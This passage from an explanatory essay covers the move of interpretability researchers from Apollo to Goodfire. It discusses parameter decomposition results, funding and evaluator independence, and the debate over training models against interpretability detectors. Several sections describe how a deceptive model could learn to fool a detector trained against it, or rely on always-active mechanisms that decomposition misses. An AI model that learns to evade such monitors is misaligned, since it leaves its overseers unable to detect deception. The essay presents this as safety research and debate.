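| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The differences in loss look small, but the last column shows that they undo much of the computation used in training. Late in training, a lot of computation lowers a model's loss only slightly. The only comparable figure the researchers knew of was 10%, for an SAE that replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

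The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation using features that are mostly inactive. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD gave better predictions for the same number of active pieces. That lead disappeared when they matched the methods' training objectives, although VPD coped better with a change between training and testing. VPD also seemed to avoid feature splitting, since it did not use more parts when given room for up to four times as many.

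One small experiment shows what the adversarial search adds. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers found six parts of the model that, on their own, gave "her" a probability of 0.895. Some carried the information that a princess is female, and others responded to the verb. This neat explanation is badly incomplete, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when the search chose the masks for all the other parts. A set of 150 parts kept the probability at 0.443 under the same search, but the researchers did not try to understand the whole set.

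An evaluator looking for deception could make the same mistake by accepting a short explanation that leaves out most of what the model is doing. But VPD's account is also incomplete. The decomposed model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, and by 40 after 320 steps. The researchers think better searches would help, but are unsure how much robustness a good explanation needs.

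### Whether the move helped

The research continued after the move. About a year later, the three researchers and their new colleagues had gone from toy models to a small language model. They did not need an evals team for this, because their experiments on pronouns, brackets and emoticons did not require scenarios in which a model deceives anyone.

It's harder to say how much the move helped. Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their work on SPD at Apollo, and Goodfire thanked Apollo colleagues for much of the foundational work. Only VPD clearly dates from after the move, and four of its eight authors came from outside Goodfire. Other researchers were also developing the approach. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which Casper Christensen worked on with funding from a research fellowship, extended SPD to small transformers.

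There was also no comparable team that stayed at Apollo with enough money, so nobody can tell whether the same researchers would have done as well there. If Apollo had found a large funder, the VPD paper might have come out under Apollo's name at about the same time. The record is good evidence that fundamental interpretability can succeed without evaluators in the same organization, but only weak evidence that it does better that way.

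### How close the method is to practical use

In the forum post announcing their paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the VPD researchers described their approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about".

An outside test gives some reason for doubt. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three existing models. An AI judge read five texts, four on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active, and tried to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With VPD's parts, the judge was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, an old and fairly small model, but only 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. With the paper's own method, which ties each part to a feature in the activations, the judge was right 68%, 62% and 57% of the time.

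VPD's parts were also poor targets for editing. When the researchers deleted the parts that seemed to affect a chosen feature of Qwen-3-8B, the effect was no more concentrated on that feature than if they had deleted parts at random.

Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they decomposed single matrices, while the VPD team decomposed nearly all of a model together. But they also tried filtering out low-importance parts, as the VPD team had done, and this did not fix the result on the larger models. The description "more-or-less ready" looks too generous until someone successfully decomposes a whole model of that size.

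A commenter on the announcement raised a problem that matters more for scheming. VPD looks for parts that the model needs only occasionally, but a model that was deceiving its developers might use the relevant parts almost constantly. One of the researchers replied on LessWrong that VPD can find parts that are nearly always in use, and that it had found two that direct attention to the previous word. But the method would have trouble separating several mechanisms in the same layer if all of them were always active. Nobody yet knows whether deception in an advanced model would work that way.

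No published evaluation of a frontier model appears to have used parameter decomposition. Anthropic's tests of its Claude models used steering, SAE features and other methods that work on activations. So if Sharkey's team had stayed at Apollo, its main project would probably have contributed nothing to Apollo's evaluations through 2026. The researchers could still have helped by running probes or steering experiments, but that would have taken time from the research they had set out to do.

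## Funding, commercial aims and independence

Slow research such as parameter decomposition needs funding. Apollo relied heavily on foundations and donors, while Goodfire relies on venture capital firms, which expect a profit. Some people in AI safety worry about what those investors will want from the research.

### Grants and venture capital

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
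| June 2023 | Apollo | $1,535,480 | Grant from Open Philanthropy |
| After June 2023 | Apollo | $2,178,700 | Grant from Open Philanthropy |
| April 2025 | Goodfire | $50 million | Investors led by Menlo Ventures |
| January 2026 | Apollo | Undisclosed | Investors led by 50Y |
| February 2026 | Goodfire | $150 million | Investors led by B Capital |

Goodfire's two rounds brought in about 54 times as much as Apollo's two grants. This ratio overstates the funding gap between the organizations, because Apollo also had other donors and paying clients. The terms also differed, since a foundation does not expect its grant back. The February 2026 round, which Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, valued the company at $1.25 billion, so $150 million bought roughly 11–12% of it. Those investors will profit only if Goodfire becomes worth more than $1.25 billion.

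Foundations paid for interpretability at Apollo. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) describes the new organization as having "a focus on interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive". The funder listed interpretability again when it made its second grant. If Apollo gave up this research because of money, the problem was probably funding a larger team, since at least one big donor was willing to support a small one.

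### What Goodfire sells

In 2025, Goodfire's main product was Ember, a platform that gave customers "direct, programmable access" to the features inside a model. By February 2026, the company was offering what it calls a model design environment. Customers work with Goodfire's staff to find out what a model has learned, change how it behaves and monitor it in use. Some want a more reliable model, while others want to extract knowledge that scientists don't yet have from a specialized scientific model, such as one trained on DNA. Goodfire names the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft among its partners.

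Goodfire says its mission is to "build the next generation of safe and powerful AI" by understanding it. The company sees no conflict between the two aims. For instance, a model that makes fewer things up is both safer and easier to sell. Its critics think that work to make AI more powerful will speed up a dangerous technology, whatever it does for safety.

### Whether evaluators are independent

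Gabriel Alfour is an adviser to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, and Clearer Thinking introduces him as a cofounder of the AI safety start-up Conjecture. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, Alfour (2026) argued that the whole evaluations project does harm. He thinks that evaluations are of little use until regulators have to act on the results, and that they leave the public to prove a model dangerous when companies should have to prove it safe. In an earlier post, *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he complained that AI policy organizations care too much about respectability. He suggests ControlAI as a better place for evaluators' money and time, so he has a stake in the matter.

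Alfour's third complaint is that evaluators are not independent. AI companies decide whether and when an evaluator gets access to a model, and under what confidentiality terms. Alfour says insiders have told him they can't criticize the companies publicly without losing access. He doesn't name them, so readers can't check this. But he also quotes METR's chief executive, who said on the record that METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no formal authorization to raise an alarm.

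Alfour also wants evaluators to have a different culture, different friends and different career prospects from the staff of AI companies. Otherwise, he argues, they will share the companies' blind spots and hesitate to offend people they know or may want to work for. He points to Apollo staff who had worked at OpenAI, one who left for Google DeepMind, and two cofounders who left for Goodfire, which he calls "a startup leveraging interpretability for capabilities" (what AI systems can do). Sharkey named three people who moved to Goodfire, but his count was not limited to cofounders.

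A commenter called GenericModel objected that this description would mislead anyone who didn't know Goodfire. They said capabilities made up more of its work than they would like, but far from all of it. GenericModel also pointed out that financial regulators hire from Wall Street because few other people understand finance, and thought critics should judge evaluators by their decisions. They considered the fear of losing access a much better criticism than a list of former employers.

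Alfour replied by quoting a line about designing advanced AI systems from Goodfire's website. He ignores a company's good intentions when he classifies it, so he reads "we build capabilities for good reasons" as "we build capabilities". He defended using associations as evidence, arguing that evidence only has to make a conclusion more likely. Because people hide things and documenting their conduct takes time, he said, outsiders have to use whatever other clues they have.

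He is right about that in principle, but some of his clues are weak. One was that the head of safety at the American government's AI institute had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. Another commenter noted that this was nine years earlier and revealed little about the man's work. Someone else thought it was stronger evidence because it showed that evaluators and AI companies belong to one social circle, and wished for a competent evaluator from outside it. The shared house supports the claim that the circles overlap, but it's poor evidence that anyone softened a finding.

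The move to Goodfire adds little to the case against evaluators. Goodfire doesn't build the models that Apollo tests and can't cut off Apollo's access to them. Apollo would have depended on OpenAI and Anthropic just as much if all three researchers had stayed. There are two indirect links. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's 2025 round, so the researchers joined a firm partly owned by a company whose models Apollo tests. Sharkey also kept a tie to Apollo, which could matter if Apollo ever tested a model that Goodfire had helped to train.

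The complaint about access is much more serious, and it applies equally to METR, which had no part in the move. Embedded evaluators would see more, but they would also have more to lose if a company withdrew its permission. Another commenter suggested that evaluators who rely on goodwill now could make it easier to pass a law that makes access compulsory, because lawmakers find it easier to require tests that somebody already knows how to run.

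### Training against a detector

Critics of Goodfire worry about its interest in capabilities and, more specifically, about its plan to use interpretability while a model is being trained. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which Goodfire published on the day it announced its $150 million funding round. At present, he wrote, developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and try again. He would like to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts it keeps.

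His illustration is a text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. Training on it makes a model better at maths and also more inclined to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire uses the gradient, which measures how small changes inside the network would affect its error. For each feature *i* from a sparse autoencoder, it computes the score

*sᵢ = average over t of aᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t))*

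Here *aᵢ(t)* is how active the feature is at position *t* in the text, *dᵢ* is the feature's direction in activation space, and *g(t)* is the gradient with respect to the activations at that position. A large positive or negative score marks a feature that the example would strongly affect. In McGrath's example, these include features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which nobody meant to teach.

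Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this by not working against what the training teaches. He imagines that a language model with a written constitution could eventually review every example and decide what the model in training should learn from it.

Training that penalizes whatever a detector flags becomes a problem when the unwanted trait is something like deception. The flags stop whether the model has become honest or has learned to fool the detector, and the developer can't tell which. Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked whether Goodfire was managing this risk, and used the critics' name for the practice, "The Most Forbidden Technique". Many of these critics want to keep interpretability as a held-out test, a check that a model has never been trained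 against.

McGrath accepts that naive versions have this problem. In one of Goodfire's alternatives, the detector reads a frozen copy of the model, which training can't change. The model therefore can't avoid the penalty by changing its own activations, though it might still learn to write text that doesn't set off the detector. In experiments so far, detectors have failed under some training set-ups and kept working under others.

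A commenter on Benson's post thought that choosing among parts of a gradient might be fundamentally different from penalizing bad thoughts. Another replied that it would help only if researchers could interpret every part correctly, because training pressure would otherwise shift to the parts they didn't understand. The objection is strong while the best decompositions still leave much of a model unexplained.

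McGrath's tentative solution is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a developer can run a slow and thorough test just before release. He suggests sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition for training, and activation oracles and AI agents that do interpretability research for testing. He admits that tools that share assumptions might fail together, and says that any solution needs extensive testing before anyone uses it on a frontier model.

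This would mean using Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq's method, parameter decomposition, to train models. They began it at an organization founded to detect deception, and it may end up being used more to shape models than to check them. If a developer had trained a model with parameter decomposition, an evaluator who used it to look for deception in that model would have to trust the result less.

McGrath was more definite in a LessWrong thread, *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*. He said he would endorse these methods for a risky use such as a frontier training run only if someone found a strong solution to the problem of separate training and test tools. He also committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence. His critic asked why he didn't then rule out as customers the leading AI companies, which openly say they are trying to build it.

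McGrath replied that they would be terrible customers, because there are very few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could learn the technique and use it without Goodfire. But he wouldn't rule out selling them monitors, or a training method that had passed all its tests. The critic thought that one of them might buy Goodfire. The critic also objected that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. Such agreements would make it harder for outsiders to learn from former staff whether Goodfire was keeping its promises. McGrath called the objection fair, declined to go into details, and said that the default paperwork no longer included these agreements.

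Nanda (2026), who worked at a company that might be expected to buy such methods, also defended Goodfire in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He pointed out that several safety groups, including his own, already do this research. He saw no reason in principle to treat a model's internals differently from its behaviour, which developers train on all the time even though a model can learn to fake that too. He wanted the research because he didn't know whether such training would do more good than harm in frontier models. He also doubted that interpretability was yet good enough to be worth protecting as a test. Nanda was not a complete outsider, as he had commented on McGrath's essay before publication.

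Nanda expected the leading companies to hold back because changing their training systems would be a lot of trouble. One commenter disagreed and thought the programming would take a few days at most. Another feared that companies would use any helpful method until somebody proved that it taught models to hide things, and thought they should wait for proof that it didn't.

Much of the suspicion comes from Goodfire's valuation. Nanda guessed that a leading AI company would pay at most about $25 million for a method like this, or 2% of Goodfire's valuation. If he is right, investors must be counting on something else. Nanda said training was one of several directions for Goodfire and not crucial to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this. A critic had heard the opposite from people who had worked with the company. Nanda said he was somewhat puzzled about where the profits would come from, and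 suggested scientific discoveries or customers who adapt freely available models.

McGrath, Nanda and McGrath's critic all agreed that research on this kind of training is valuable, and none proposed using it on frontier models yet. The critic doubted that a company with investors to satisfy would give up a profitable method if evidence emerged against it, a choice Goodfire has not yet had to make in public.

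### Apollo takes investors too

Apollo was roughly a charity until January 2026, when it announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC) (Apollo Research, 2026). In 2023, it had warned that for-profit work could bring misaligned incentives. Goodfire is also a PBC, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* presents two of Goodfire's founders as balancing alignment research with "a public-benefit business model".

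Apollo said it moved to a new company because demand for its research and evals was growing quickly and it didn't think a non-profit could keep up. It also expected AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape, starting with a product that monitors AI agents. Apollo says it had told foundations all along that it might make this change. The new company bought the charity's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm.

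To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. If the board grows to six, the sixth seat will also be a mission seat. Mission directors would hold a third of the votes on a board of either size, so the other directors could outvote them. Apollo has mentioned no veto, though it says it is working on further safeguards. It also keeps its product team separate from research, and philanthropy still pays for some of the research and governance work.

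These measures leave some awkward incentives in place. Apollo wants its first monitoring customers to be companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which may include companies whose models it evaluates. A harsh report could lose Apollo a sale, while alarming results about AI agents in general could help it sell monitors. Nobody has shown that either incentive has affected Apollo's findings, but readers of its reports now have to consider both.

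Juniper Ventures invested in both Apollo's seed round and Goodfire's $150 million round. It led neither round and was one of ten investors that Apollo named, so this is very weak evidence of influence over either company. But it does make it harder to treat Apollo as the independent one based on its funding alone. What each company sells matters more. Apollo's product monitors AI agents as they work, while Goodfire also offers to change the model itself.

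### Whether Goodfire could audit models

Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* describes Goodfire's tools as a way to see how an AI system thinks and to edit out harmful behaviour. A company that can do both might reasonably offer to audit models. Neither Goodfire nor its critics seem to have discussed this possibility at length, so what follows is inference.

Goodfire would be a poor choice to audit a model it had helped to train, because it would be assessing its own work and a bad result would give customers a reason not to buy its product. Using separate tools for training and testing might keep the test technically sound, but Goodfire would still choose the test, interpret the result and decide what to publish.

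Goodfire could be a useful auditor of a model it had never worked on, because few organizations know as much about reading a network's internals. But the developer might become a customer, which would give Goodfire a reason to soften its criticism or to look hardest for faults it knows how to fix. A regulator could reduce both temptations by choosing and paying the auditor itself, requiring it to publish its methods, and forbidding it to sell improvements to the same developer for some years.

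Goodfire could more easily be credible as a supplier that sells or publishes its tools and lets an outside evaluator choose the model, run the test and report the result. The evaluator would need to know which tools the developer had already used in training, and Goodfire would have to be willing to disclose that even when its customer wanted it kept secret.
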